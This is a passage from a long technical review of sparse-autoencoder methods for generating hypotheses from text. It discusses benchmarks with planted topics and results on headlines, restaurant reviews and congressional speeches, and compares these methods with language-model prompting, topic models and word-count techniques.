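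The bound is more useful for large effects. The significant hypotheses about Yelp reviews separated ratings by 1.1 to 2.5 stars, which is 0.28 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Latents with scores near the top of that range would keep some guaranteed separation even at δ = 0.41.

In practice, labels usually do much better than the worst case, which requires every missed headline to win and every wrongly marked one to lose. If the mistakes are unrelated to the outcome, missed headlines win as often as other active ones, and wrongly marked headlines win as often as other inactive ones. A label with the same precision and recall of 0.8 then keeps 78% of the latent's separation, which falls from 0.16 to 0.12. The Yelp experiment with ten labels per latent is consistent with this milder case. The best labels for the 20 latents together explained 76% of the variation in ratings, and the worst explained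 61%. For 17 of the 20 latents, the best label predicted ratings better than the worst one.

The inequality still helps diagnose failures, because a weak hypothesis must come from a weak latent, an unfaithful label or both. It also explains why a predictive neuron in an ordinary network is of little use to an analyst. The neuron may separate the outcomes well, but if no short description matches its behaviour, δ is large.

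However, the proof is not specific to SAEs. Z could be a cluster from a topic model or a neuron in a network trained to predict clicks. The case for SAEs depends on the empirical claim that their latents are both predictive and easy to label. The proof also considers each latent alone, as either on or off, whereas the lasso selects latents jointly using their numerical values.

### Whether the distinction holds up

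Peng and colleagues distinguished between known and unknown concepts after the results were available, with the stated aim of reconciling those results. One of the two positive examples they examine in detail, HypotheSAEs, is their own method. Sorting a handful of existing papers into two groups is weak evidence that the grouping explains the results, since the papers also differ in their models, data and strength of baselines.

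In January 2025, Wu and colleagues had already noted that the supervised methods in AxBench need concepts to be known in advance, while SAEs do not, and that the two could complement each other. But they did not predict that SAEs would outperform supervised methods at discovery.

There are exceptions for both known and unknown concepts. With known concepts, Jørgensen and Hansen got much better steering from SAEs by changing how they labelled and selected latents, and Peng and colleagues cite several favourable results, especially where cost matters. With unknown concepts, Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to look for faults in datasets. This counts as discovery because nobody had named the faults beforehand, but they then found that an ordinary classifier could lead them to the same faults.

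Another of the team's experiments shows how much the results depend on the baseline. On 60 of the datasets, the team pooled latents over all tokens, as text analysis usually does. SAE classifiers that took each latent's highest value beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% without pooling. When the team gave the baselines a good way to pool over tokens as well, the figure fell to 8.7%. In a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team says promising results for SAEs kept disappearing like this once they had tried hard to find a strong baseline.

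Kantamneni and colleagues concede that SAEs have one theoretical advantage in exploration. A classifier trained to separate two groups of texts learns a single direction that blends everything that distinguishes them. SAE latents can split that difference into many concepts of varying importance. This implies that SAEs will help most when an outcome has several causes and least when one obvious property explains it.

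The distinction also conflates whether the analyst already knows the concept with whether anyone checks the result. Suppose a hospital wants to find every clinical note that mentions a fall, which is a known concept. It could use a latent to pick out 500 candidate notes and have a judge read only those. The judge would remove the false alarms, so an imprecise latent would do little harm. An analyst who reports a latent's label without testing it has discovered something, but without the protection that Peng and colleagues describe.

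### What checking cannot reveal

In the hospital example, the judge never sees the notes that the latent missed. Hypothesis generation has the same gap, because testing 20 hypotheses on held-out texts shows which of them are wrong but not whether the method missed any others.

SAEs may miss many of the features in a dataset. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic data for which the researchers knew the true features. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance in the data. This shows that good reconstruction is not evidence that an SAE has found every feature. The recovery rate may differ for real texts such as headlines, which may be easier or harder than synthetic vectors, and an analyst needs only the concepts that matter for the outcome.

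The omissions are also unlikely to be random. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each SAE design makes assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts, and is biased towards concepts that fit those assumptions. Repeating an analysis with the same design could therefore miss the same concepts.

Comparing predictions from the hypotheses with predictions from the original embeddings gives a rough idea of how much is missing from the hypotheses. Movva and colleagues suggest that there may be little left to find if the two sets of predictions are about equally good.

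However, this comparison is insensitive to rare concepts. Yelp reviews that mentioned food poisoning had ratings 2.3 stars lower than the rest, but this concept alone accounted for only 2% of the variation in ratings because few reviews mentioned it. An SAE that missed food poisoning would score almost as well, even though a health inspector would probably want that finding more than any other.

### Objections and rivals

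Peng and colleagues give examples from several fields of questions where the difficulty is naming the relevant concepts: what information from court hearings judges use when they set bail, which symptoms in medical records predict outcomes, and which features of an application affect a language model's hiring decisions. These examples answer a possible objection that the most important problems, such as steering a language model, involve known concepts, so success at discovery is no reason to invest in SAEs. Peng and colleagues add that models often predict an outcome from text better than any theory does. The theories must therefore be missing something, and a list of predictive concepts is a way to look for it.

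Others may think the distinction is too strong, because SAEs could yet prove useful for known concepts as well. Peng and colleagues do not rule this out, and they say that anyone who holds this view should still find SAE research promising. The steering results of Jørgensen and Hansen support the objection but do not weaken the case for discovery.

Neither view addresses the most direct rival, which is to show a language model some of the texts and ask it for candidate concepts. In a footnote, Peng and colleagues do mention classifiers built on concepts proposed by a language model, but they class these concepts as known beforehand, "either by an expert or an LLM". This is hard to reconcile with their own definition, under which a concept is unknown if the researcher cannot specify it in advance. A concept proposed by a language model can be just as new to the researcher as one found by an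 SAE, and a judge can check it in the same way.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains why an SAE might beat a classifier at discovery, but not why it should beat a language model. Movva and colleagues make a practical argument for the latter, that limits on input and reasoning meant a language model could use only a few labelled examples at a time, whereas an SAE and a lasso can use every text in the collection. This argument has weakened now that language models can handle longer inputs. The original comparison also used GPT-4o-mini to propose hypotheses in HypoGeniC, the method based on prompting a language model, but the stronger GPT-4o to write the labels in HypotheSAEs.

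## Experiments with planted answers

On real data, nobody can count the patterns that a method missed. An experiment with planted answers avoids this problem because the researcher builds the dataset around a known pattern, withholds that pattern from the method, and compares the method's hypotheses with it. Such an experiment can also compare an SAE with its most direct alternative, a language model that reads the texts itself.

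### Topics hidden in a yes-or-no label

Movva and colleagues used collections that people had sorted by topic. Wikipedia's editors had filed 11,979 articles under 69 narrow subcategories, such as episodes of *The Simpsons*. The team gave articles in the five largest subcategories the outcome 1 and all others 0, which made 15% of the articles positive. A harder version used the 15 largest subcategories, which made 35% positive. Another dataset, Bills, has about 21,000 bills from the US Congress from 2007 to 2017. Its positive bills belong to the five most common of 70 subtopics, such as the tax code.

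Each method was given only the texts and their outcomes. It had to produce as many hypotheses as there were hidden topics, ideally one for each.

GPT-4o-mini then marked 2,000 held-out texts for each hypothesis. To match hypotheses to topics, the team correlated these marks with the true topics and applied the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. Suppose the hidden topics are roads and battles, and a method offers two hypotheses about highways. The first correlates 0.8 with roads and 0.1 with battles, and the second 0.6 and 0. Matching the first to roads and the second to battles gives a total of 0.8, while the reverse gives 0.7. The algorithm therefore matches the second hypothesis to battles, where it scores close to zero, so repeated hypotheses lower a method's score.

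Movva and colleagues computed three scores. F1 measures how well the marks for a hypothesis agree with the true members of its matched topic. GPT-4o rates surface similarity by comparing the wording of the hypothesis and the topic, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for a distinct one. AUC measures how well all the hypotheses together predict the outcome.

| Dataset and score | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
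|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 5 topics: F1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wikipedia, 5 topics: surface similarity | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Wikipedia, 5 topics: AUC | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Wikipedia, 15 topics: F1 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia, 15 topics: surface similarity | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Wikipedia, 15 topics: AUC | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Bills, 5 topics: F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
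| Bills, 5 topics: surface similarity | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Bills, 5 topics: AUC | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

HypotheSAEs came first on eight of the nine measures, but its lead over the topic model BERTopic was small. Its F1 was higher by 0.06 on average and by only 0.02 on Bills. BERTopic scored 0.10 higher on surface similarity for Bills. With five hypotheses, GPT-4o grading one of them "same" instead of "related" would produce that gap. The clearest difference was on the five Wikipedia topics, where BERTopic produced redundant hypotheses about state highways and none about battles.

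The much larger lead over HypoGeniC is probably due in part to the design. A random batch of 20 Wikipedia articles contains about three positive ones, most likely from two or three unrelated topics. A language model looking for what they share has little evidence to use, whereas the lasso can select a separate latent for each topic using thousands of articles.

Most of HypotheSAEs' errors were near misses. For the subcategory on road infrastructure in the northeastern United States, it proposed "is about a New York State Route". GPT-4o graded this hypothesis as related, and the hypothesis had an F1 of 0.71. If every article that the judge marked as matching the hypothesis belonged to the subcategory, this score means that the hypothesis covered 55% of the subcategory's articles.

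The two scores can rank near misses differently. GPT-4o graded the hypothesis "is about hurricanes or tropical storms" as the same as the planted topic, Atlantic tropical cyclones, but its F1 was only 0.52, probably because the judge also marked texts about storms in other oceans. The hypothesis about New York picks out its topic more accurately, although an analyst who read only the wording would prefer the hurricane one.

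Movva and colleagues also used their knowledge of the answers to adjust a setting. For the Wikipedia articles, they drew GPT-4o's examples from the top fifth of a latent's values instead of the top tenth, to get labels about as broad as the subcategories. They compare this to choosing the minimum cluster size in BERTopic. An analyst with a new dataset would have to guess the right breadth, as well as the number of hypotheses to ask for.

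### A floor and a ceiling for the scores

A surface similarity of 0.30 is hard to interpret without knowing what a blind guess would score. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* includes this comparison in a newer experiment on congressional bills. The paper is mainly about how to adjust for other variables, but it also compares the ordinary SAE method with direct prompting.

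In the simplest version, two collections cover the same six topics, but each topic has a different subtopic in each collection. Under health, for example, one collection might have bills on mental health and the other bills on the drug industry. Every method produces three hypotheses, and only differences within the three social-policy topics count as correct. A method without this information will use some of its hypotheses on the other topics, which lowers its score.

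| Method | Surface similarity | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling: GPT-4.1 sees examples sorted by the true difference | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SAE and lasso | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 reads a sample of bills with their topics | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 reads a sample of bills | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Floor: GPT-4.1 sees bills split at random | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The SAE's hypotheses were much closer in wording to the planted answers than those from direct prompting, which were hardly better than the floor. The SAE had no clear advantage on F1, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better when it was also told which bills belonged to the social-policy topics.

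The floor can be high. In another version, where the differences between the collections reversed over time, random splits scored 0.42 on surface similarity against 0.48 for the SAE, and had a higher F1 than the SAE. Bills cover a limited range of subjects, so a guess about health or taxes will often be related to one of the planted answers. HypoGeniC's 0.30 on the Bills dataset may therefore reflect almost no recovery.

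### Known differences of genre, tone and behaviour

Jiang and colleagues tested dataset diffing on known differences. They compared descriptions of films in one genre with 500 descriptions of films outside it. They also had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot answers in 13 tones, such as "friendly and personable", and compared each set of rewrites with the originals. GPT-5 then graded how well the labels of the five latents that differed most matched the true genre or tone.

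The SAE averaged 0.75 on genre and 0.80 on tone. For a casual tone, the top latent's label was "Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns", which matched directly. For an organised tone, the top latent's label described question-and-answer transitions in educational content, which GPT-5 graded as related. For an imaginative tone, the top latent's label described groups gathering to share stories, which scored zero. These labels were ready-made, so relabelling the latents using the texts being analysed might have helped.

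As a baseline, the team gave both sets of texts to GPT-5 and asked for one sentence on the main difference. This scored 0.90 on genre and 0.78 on tone, about as well as the SAE or better, even though the grading favoured the SAE. The grading prompt told GPT-5 to use the closest match when it received several items, so the SAE in effect had five guesses. Each of these datasets has one dominant difference, which leaves little for an SAE to disentangle.

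Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, planted behaviours instead of topics or tones. They compared ordinary chat models with versions that researchers had trained to behave in a known way. One version gave risky financial advice. An SAE method found this, and so did a method that had a language model list and cluster the differences. Only the language-model method noticed that this version's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. The other version assumed that the user was a woman, and neither method found this. The team found that the assumption hardly ever showed in the answers, so no method that reads only the answers could have detected it.

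### Correlations between arbitrary concepts

Dataset diffing needs at least two collections, but Jiang and colleagues also searched single collections for concepts that tend to occur in the same texts. Such pairs can expose a bias or a quirk of how the data was assembled. They later used this method on the training data of the chatbot Tulu 3. The 61,521 labelled latents form about 1.9 billion possible pairs, far too many for a judge to check, but counting how often two latents are active together takes little compute.

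The measure they used is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))] / (−log P(i, j))

Here P(i) is the share of texts on which latent i is active, and P(i, j) is the share on which both latents are active. NPMI is 0 if the latents are active together as often as they would be by chance, and 1 if neither is ever active without the other.

Many pairs with a high NPMI are uninteresting, such as "dog" and "pet", so the team kept only pairs whose labels had a text-embedding similarity below 0.2. It also dropped labels about syntax. On real data, it dropped pairs that mostly activate on the same or neighbouring tokens, because such pairs are often one concept with two labels.

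Suppose that, in 1,000 texts, a latent for Croatian is active in 10 and a latent for emojis is active in 12, including all 10 Croatian texts. By chance, both would be active in only 0.12 texts on average. The NPMI is log(0.01/0.00012)/(−log 0.01) = 0.96, well above the cut-off of 0.6 that the team used on real data. If the emoji latent were active in 100 texts, again including all 10 Croatian ones, the NPMI would be 0.5, below the cut-off. The method can therefore miss a pair of concepts even if one always appears with the other, when the other is common.

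An alternative measure, the larger of the two conditional probabilities, would be 1 in both cases. Jiang and colleagues found it hard to choose a cut-off for this measure because so many pairs scored high on it, so they preferred NPMI.

To test the method, the researchers added 10 texts written by a language model to 990 texts from the Pile, a large and varied collection used to train language models. The planted texts were in Croatian with many emojis, explained baseball rules in slang, or argued for conservative economic views in an academic tone. The last kind contained two correlations, because economics appeared with both an academic tone and a conservative slant. The SAE method recovered all the planted correlations. As a baseline, a language model read all 1,000 texts and named up to ten correlations between different concepts. When the researchers shuffled the texts ten times, the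 model found the planted correlations in some orders and missed them in others, even at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from its output.

In a larger test with 10,000 texts, the SAE method again recovered the planted pairs. The language model read the texts in ten batches of 1,000, and the table shows in how many batches it found each correlation.

| Planted correlation | 0.2% of texts planted | 0.5% | 1% |
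|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative slant | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Any single batch was unreliable, but at 0.5% the results from all ten batches together included all four correlations. Pooling the batches and having a judge check the results would have worked at 0.5%, but not at 0.2%.

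The scoring also favoured the SAE. The language model could name ten correlations per batch, whereas the SAE method returned every pair that passed the filters, and the team counted a planted correlation as recovered if that list included relevant pairs. The team identified relevant pairs by keywords, so a label about Russian counted for the Croatian texts and one about "valley girl" speech counted for the baseball slang. The test shows that the list contained relevant pairs, but an analyst who didn't know what to look for would still have to notice them and read the corresponding texts.

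Jiang and colleagues then checked how many of the pairs found in real text were truly correlated. They used 5,000 online comments from the CivilComments dataset and 5,000 texts from the Pile. They relabelled both latents in each pair, had a judge mark each concept separately, and recomputed the NPMI from those marks. The SAE's pairs generally scored higher than pairs from a language model or from a correlated topic model, which learns themes from word counts and allows those themes to occur together.

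In CivilComments, offensive language coincided with mentions of race, gender and religion. In the Pile, questions and answers coincided with software, and biography with lists of categories. The first pair came from Stack Exchange texts and the second from Wikipedia texts, two of the Pile's main sources.

This is good evidence that the SAE's pairs reflect properties of the texts and are not just the result of bad labels. It is weaker evidence that they are more useful, because the SAE method selected pairs by NPMI and the team then scored all methods by NPMI. In the Pile, the language model paired medical studies with specialised medical terminology, which scored 0.94 but is unsurprising. It also suggested that criticism of media bias in CivilComments goes with discussion of Russian interference in elections, but this pair scored 0 because the judge never found the two together.

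### How planted patterns differ from real ones

In the Wikipedia test, the topic completely determined the outcome, since every article about a *Simpsons* episode was labelled positive. Real effects are weaker. For example, headlines that mention surprise win only somewhat more often than others. A method could therefore recover every planted topic and still often miss effects of that size.

Most planted answers are also topics, which people have already labelled in many texts. The exceptions are tone, slang, and the sentiment and writing style varied in a synthetic clustering test by Jiang and colleagues. But a language model wrote those texts on instruction, and it may have exaggerated the requested property more than a human writer would.

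Language models also did most of the scoring. In Movva and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o both wrote the SAE's labels and graded their wording. This problem affects F1 less because F1 compares the judge's marks with categories that people assigned. The rival methods relied on models from 2024 and 2025, and a stronger model that reads the texts directly might do considerably better now.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) describes further problems with matching hypotheses to a fixed list of planted answers. A hypothesis can be true without being on the list, and one that names the right variables can still get the direction or size of the effect wrong. The paper's benchmark has 351 planted mechanisms, but they are in tabular data rather than text.

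HypoBench is a newer benchmark for text, with 194 datasets according to *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026). In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ran HypotheSAEs on five of its tasks with real outcomes, such as recognising deception. When GPT-4o used hypotheses to classify new texts from the same sources, its accuracy averaged 70% with those from HypotheSAEs, 77% with those from HypoGeniC and 81% with those from the team's own method, in which language-model agents propose hypotheses and test them statistically. Its accuracy was 72% without any hypotheses.

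HypoGeniC did better than HypotheSAEs on these tasks, although it had done far worse on the planted topics. One likely reason is that each task had fewer than 1,000 examples, which is little text for training an SAE. On 40,000 congressional speeches, HypotheSAEs was slightly ahead, 74% to 73%.

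## Predicting recorded outcomes: headlines, reviews and speeches

When a dataset has no planted answers, researchers can still test whether a method's hypotheses predict the outcomes recorded for new texts. Movva and colleagues ran this test on HypotheSAEs and three competing methods (BERTopic, NLParam and HypoGeniC), using headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress.

### How the test works

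Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset without access to the held-out texts. The team then tested all four methods the same way, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and all 20 hypotheses in one regression. They counted the significant hypotheses, which penalises repetition, and measured how well all 20 together predicted the outcome. The measure of prediction was AUC for headlines and speeches, and R², the share of variation explained, for star ratings.

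In *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, a lecture for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) point out that it doesn't matter how a method produced its hypotheses if the method never used the test data. The same test therefore works for hypotheses from an SAE, a topic model or a person's intuition.

| Dataset | Outcome | Training | Validation | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
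| Upworthy headlines, in pairs | which headline had the higher click rate | 8,800 | 1,000 | 4,400 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | 1 to 5 stars | 200,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Speeches in Congress, in chunks | speaker's party | 114,000 | 16,000 | 12,000 |

Upworthy sometimes used the same headline in several experiments, so splitting the data by experiment could have put one headline in both the training and held-out sets. Movva and colleagues made sure that no headline appeared in both.

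For headlines, a separation score of 0.16 is a difference in how often they win their pair, not a 16% increase in clicks. Each pair contains only the most and least clicked headlines from an experiment, so the test leaves out those in between, whose results are probably harder to predict.

### Results on the three datasets

HypotheSAEs produced 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, compared with 24 for NLParam, 23 for BERTopic and 20 for HypoGeniC.

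| Method | Headlines: significant | AUC | Reviews: significant | R² | Speeches: significant | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 0.69 | 15 | 0.76 | 15 | 0.70 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 0.62 | 12 | 0.65 | 10 | 0.64 |
| NLParam | 5 | 0.66 | 11 | 0.58 | 8 | 0.65 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 0.65 | 12 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.68 |

The sparse autoencoder method's lead in significant hypotheses was largest on headlines. That comparison is the fairest, because every method could use all the training pairs, whereas NLParam and HypoGeniC were too expensive to run on more than 20,000 reviews or speech chunks. The methods' predictive scores were much closer than their counts of significant hypotheses.

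HypoGeniC predicted review ratings better than HypotheSAEs did, the only one of the nine comparisons that HypotheSAEs lost. Movva and colleagues object that HypoGeniC's most predictive hypotheses nearly restate the rating. A restaurant owner would learn nothing from "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", for example, though that hypothesis alone explained 67% of the variation in ratings.

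The same objection applies to some of HypotheSAEs' own hypotheses. Of its 15 significant hypotheses for reviews, two are about enthusiastic language and exclamation marks, and another is about food or an experience being mediocre. Six more are about bad service or staff behaviour. With 10,000 held-out reviews, hypotheses that overlap heavily can each be significant, so the 15 hypotheses represent fewer than 15 separate insights.

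### What the hypotheses were

The table lists some of the significant hypotheses. The last column shows how well each one predicts the outcome on its own, measured by AUC for headlines and speeches and by R² for reviews.

| Hypothesis | Separation score | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Headlines** (share of wins) | | |
| mentions photography or images | +0.26 | 0.51 |
| evokes discomfort or embarrassment | +0.16 | 0.58 |
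| focuses on a woman and her personal journey | +0.14 | 0.52 |
| asks the reader a question | −0.12 | 0.53 |
| mentions actions that help a community | −0.16 | 0.53 |
| **Reviews** (stars) | | |
| mentions plans to return or order again | +1.20 | 0.17 |
| mentions problems with food safety or hygiene | −1.98 | 0.15 |
| mentions dishonest or unethical business practices | −2.48 | 0.17 |
| **Speeches** (share of Republicans) | | |
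| contains the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" | +0.30 | 0.53 |
| discusses illegal immigration | +0.15 | 0.51 |
| discusses economic growth | +0.01 | 0.50 |
| criticises government policies or actions | −0.29 | 0.63 |
| criticises the administration's handling of the Iraq war | −0.45 | 0.52 |

A hypothesis can have a large separation score and still predict little, because few texts contain the concept. When two outcomes are equally common, a yes-or-no concept that is present in a share p of texts and has separation score S has

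AUC = 0.5 + 2 × S × p × (1 − p)

where S is taken without its sign. The parties are almost evenly represented in the speeches, so the formula gives a rough idea of how common each concept is. Criticism of the Iraq war appears in about 2% of chunks, and criticism of government policies in about a third. The Iraq hypothesis says more about a speech that it applies to, but the broader one helps to classify far more speeches.

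A hypothesis can also be significant in the regression while barely separating the parties, as with the one about economic growth. Overall, chunks that discuss growth were about equally likely to come from Republicans and Democrats, but the regression compares chunks that are alike on the other 19 hypotheses. The results may differ because Democrats often mentioned growth while attacking government policy, which other hypotheses already account for.

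Three of the 15 significant hypotheses about speeches link Republicans to requests for unanimous consent, committee hearings and the timing of votes. This is probably because Republicans controlled both chambers from 2005 to 2007, and the majority party manages the schedule. These patterns are real but reveal little about what the parties believed.

### What the SAE contributed

HypotheSAEs uses an SAE, but it also differs from its rivals in how it labels and selects hypotheses. To isolate the SAE's contribution, Movva and colleagues tested three versions of the procedure without one. The first applied the lasso directly to the 1,536 entries of the text embedding. The second compressed the embedding to 256 values with principal component analysis (PCA) before applying the lasso. The third trained a network with 20 neurons to predict the outcome, and labelled those neurons.

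| Version | Significant hypotheses | Average predictive score | Average label fidelity (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With SAE | 45 of 60 | 0.717 | 0.84 |
| Embedding entries | 30 of 60 | 0.706 | 0.55 |
| PCA | 23 of 60 | 0.697 | 0.55 |
| 20-neuron network | 27 of 60 | 0.699 | 0.64 |

The predictive score averages the two AUCs and the R². The best version without an SAE still produced more significant hypotheses than any of the three rival methods. HypotheSAEs produced 21 more significant hypotheses than NLParam. By this comparison, the SAE accounts for 15 of those 21 and the rest of the procedure for the other six.

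The SAE hardly improved prediction, and its main benefit was a wider range of hypotheses with more faithful labels. Labels for the raw embedding entries had an average F1 of 0.55, below the 0.67 that a label fitting every text would get on an evenly split sample, yet the resulting hypotheses predicted outcomes almost as well as those from the SAE. Movva and colleagues found that the versions without an SAE tended to produce generic labels. A generic property such as dissatisfaction can predict a rating well even if it describes the embedding entry badly, so predictive accuracy is poor evidence that a label is faithful.

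### Whether the findings were useful and new

Three computational social scientists who had not worked on the project rated all four methods' significant hypotheses about headlines and speeches, in random order. They judged a hypothesis helpful if a researcher studying the dataset would want to explore it further and could do so, and interpretable if it was clear enough to apply to new texts. By majority vote, 24 of HypotheSAEs' 30 hypotheses were helpful, 29 were interpretable and 23 were both. BERTopic came second, with seven that were both.

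Much of that gap exists because HypotheSAEs produced more hypotheses that were significant, so more of them were rated. Raters judged 30 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, of which 23 (77%) succeeded, and 11 from BERTopic, of which seven (64%) succeeded. The team left out the Yelp hypotheses to save the raters time, so these counts exclude the dataset with the most repetition.

Movva and colleagues tested whether the headline findings were new by comparing them with five hypotheses from Batista and Ross (2024), who had used a language model to find what makes Upworthy headlines succeed and had validated the results with human annotators. Predictions from these five hypotheses alone had an AUC of 0.59 on the held-out pairs. Adding the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant.

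The comparison is uneven because it sets 15 hypotheses against five. But HypotheSAEs' full set of 20 had an AUC of 0.69 without the earlier five, which suggests that the set covered most of what those five could predict. The result does not show that all 15 were new to experts. For instance, earlier studies using word lists had already linked negative words to more clicks.

### Later studies with other outcomes

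Dell and Rambachan applied HypotheSAEs to a survey by Andre and colleagues (2026), in which households explained the causes of inflation in their own words. The outcome to predict was each respondent's expected inflation rate. The dataset was much smaller, with 2,951 answers, of which 589 were held out. The baseline was also unusually demanding, because people had read every answer and coded the causes it mentioned.

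Ten structured variables, which did not come from the written answers, explained 10.8% of the variation in expectations on the held-out answers. Adding 20 concepts named by HypotheSAEs raised this to 14.7%, about half the gain from adding 479 hand-coded features instead, which raised it to 18.4%. Using the latents instead of their labels gave 16.7%, so having a language model put the latents into words lost about a third of their contribution.

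Some of the concepts matched the hand-coded categories, such as monetary policy and supply chains. Others predicted expectations but had no close match, including blaming President Biden (particularly by nickname), pipeline shutdowns and government "giveaways". The method is meant to find unknown concepts like these. However, the comparison may overstate how well HypotheSAEs performs relative to hand-coding. A regression with 479 features is hard to fit on fewer than 2,400 answers, so the hand-coding may contain more information than the regression captured.

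In education, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* used lesson transcripts to look for what distinguishes teachers who handle pupils' mistakes in mathematics well from those who handle them badly. It compared ordinary HypotheSAEs with a version that adjusts for how much the teacher had to manage behaviour. Each version produced ten hypotheses, three of which had no counterpart in the other's list. The ordinary version's three included using management language to enforce compliance, while the adjusted version's included organising small groups in which pupils explain concepts to one another.

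Two education researchers who had worked with the transcripts rated the helpfulness of each hypothesis from 1 to 5. The three from the ordinary version averaged 2.33, and the three from the adjusted version averaged 3.00. Including a similar comparison on speeches in Congress, the averages were 2.50 and 3.10. This evidence is thin because each overall average covers only five hypotheses, with two raters per hypothesis. The raters were also asked to take behaviour management into account, which favours the version designed to account for it. The averages leave out hypotheses that both versions found, so they do not measure how useful HypotheSAEs was overall.

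An SAE isn't always necessary for this kind of work. Dell and Rambachan also describe a study by Baron and colleagues (2026) of investigators in Michigan who decide whether to open a child protection case. The team trained a model to predict that decision from text embeddings of case notes. They then selected notes with high and low predictions from families with similar risk according to administrative records, and asked a language model how the two groups of notes differed. The model's output listed five themes, such as corroborated injuries and evidence of adequate care.

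On held-out notes, these themes achieved about 84% of the embedding model's improvement in AUC over chance. If five themes are enough, the decision may depend on only a few properties of the notes, and an SAE should help least in such cases. Dell and Rambachan say that researchers have rarely compared these approaches systematically, so it is unclear whether an SAE would have found more.

The outcome can also be a mistake by a text classifier. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built an interface called SAEfarer for investigating such mistakes. If a classifier sometimes files science and technology news under business, an analyst can rank the latents by how often the classifier makes this error on articles that activate them, then read examples and look for what they share.

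Five doctoral students who research interpretability spent 30 minutes exploring a news classifier with the tool. They generally found the rankings helpful, but some complained that latents were hard to interpret. Because the tool showed only short excerpts, they sometimes couldn't tell whether the classifier or the article's topic label was wrong. The study tested usability and did not check any discoveries on new articles. This matters because a latent active on only a few articles can reach the top of the ranking by chance.

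### What a significant hypothesis establishes

If a hypothesis passes the held-out test, the association it describes also holds in new texts from the same source. Passing the test does not show that adding the concept to a text would change the outcome.

The Upworthy data come closest to showing that a concept affects the outcome, because the website assigned headlines to visitors at random. If one headline reliably gets more clicks than another for the same article, the headline caused the difference. But the concept may not be the reason, since a writer who mentions shock may also write a longer headline or withhold more of the story. The regression adjusts for the other 19 hypotheses but not for anything that all 20 leave out. To measure the effect of surprise itself, an editor would have to write pairs of headlines that differ only in that respect and show them to visitors at random.

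The text and rating of a Yelp review both express the same customer's opinion, so exclamation marks can predict a high rating without causing it, although food poisoning may well cause a low one. Speakers belong to a party before they speak, so hypotheses about speeches describe how each party talks. Even that can depend on other factors, as when a party's use of procedural language depends on whether it holds the majority. An analyst can adjust for such a factor when selecting latents, but *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* warns that this does not turn the hypotheses into causal claims, because the adjustment may omit other factors.

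## Comparison with word counts, word lists and topic models

Long before SAEs existed, social scientists looked for patterns in large collections of text by comparing how often two groups used each word, counting words from a fixed list, or fitting a topic model. These methods differ from SAEs mainly in their unit of analysis, which limits what a finding can express.

### What each method measures

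The simplest way to compare two groups of texts is to rank words by how much more often one group uses them. Raw ratios put rare words at the top, because a word that one group used three times and the other never used has an infinite ratio. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, dealt with this through Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls estimates that rest on little data towards zero. A common version of their score is

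z = (log O₁ − log O₂) / √(1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α))

where y₁ and y₂ are the number of times each group used the word, α is a small number added to both counts, and O₁ and O₂ are the odds of the word in each group after this addition.

Suppose each group wrote 100,000 words and α is 1. If the first group used a word three times and the second never did, the word's odds are four times as high in the first group, but z is only 1.2. If the first group used a word 300 times and the second used it 200 times, the odds are only 1.5 times as high, but z is 4.4. The topica software guide *Distinguishing words* treats z as significant when it is above about 1.96 or below about −1.96. The calculation also works for n-grams, which are sequences of n words such as "oil companies".

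Word-list methods start from a concept and a list of words associated with it. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), the best-known software of this kind, has lists for categories such as negative emotion and scores a text by the percentage of its words that appear on each list. Because somebody has to write the list first, these methods suit concepts that are already known.

Topic models find their own categories. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei and colleagues introduced in 2003, treats a topic as a set of probabilities for words. It assumes that each document came from a random process:

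1. Draw the document's topic proportions, such as 70% energy and 30% family budgets.
2. For each word, draw one topic according to those proportions.
3. Draw the word itself from that topic's probabilities.

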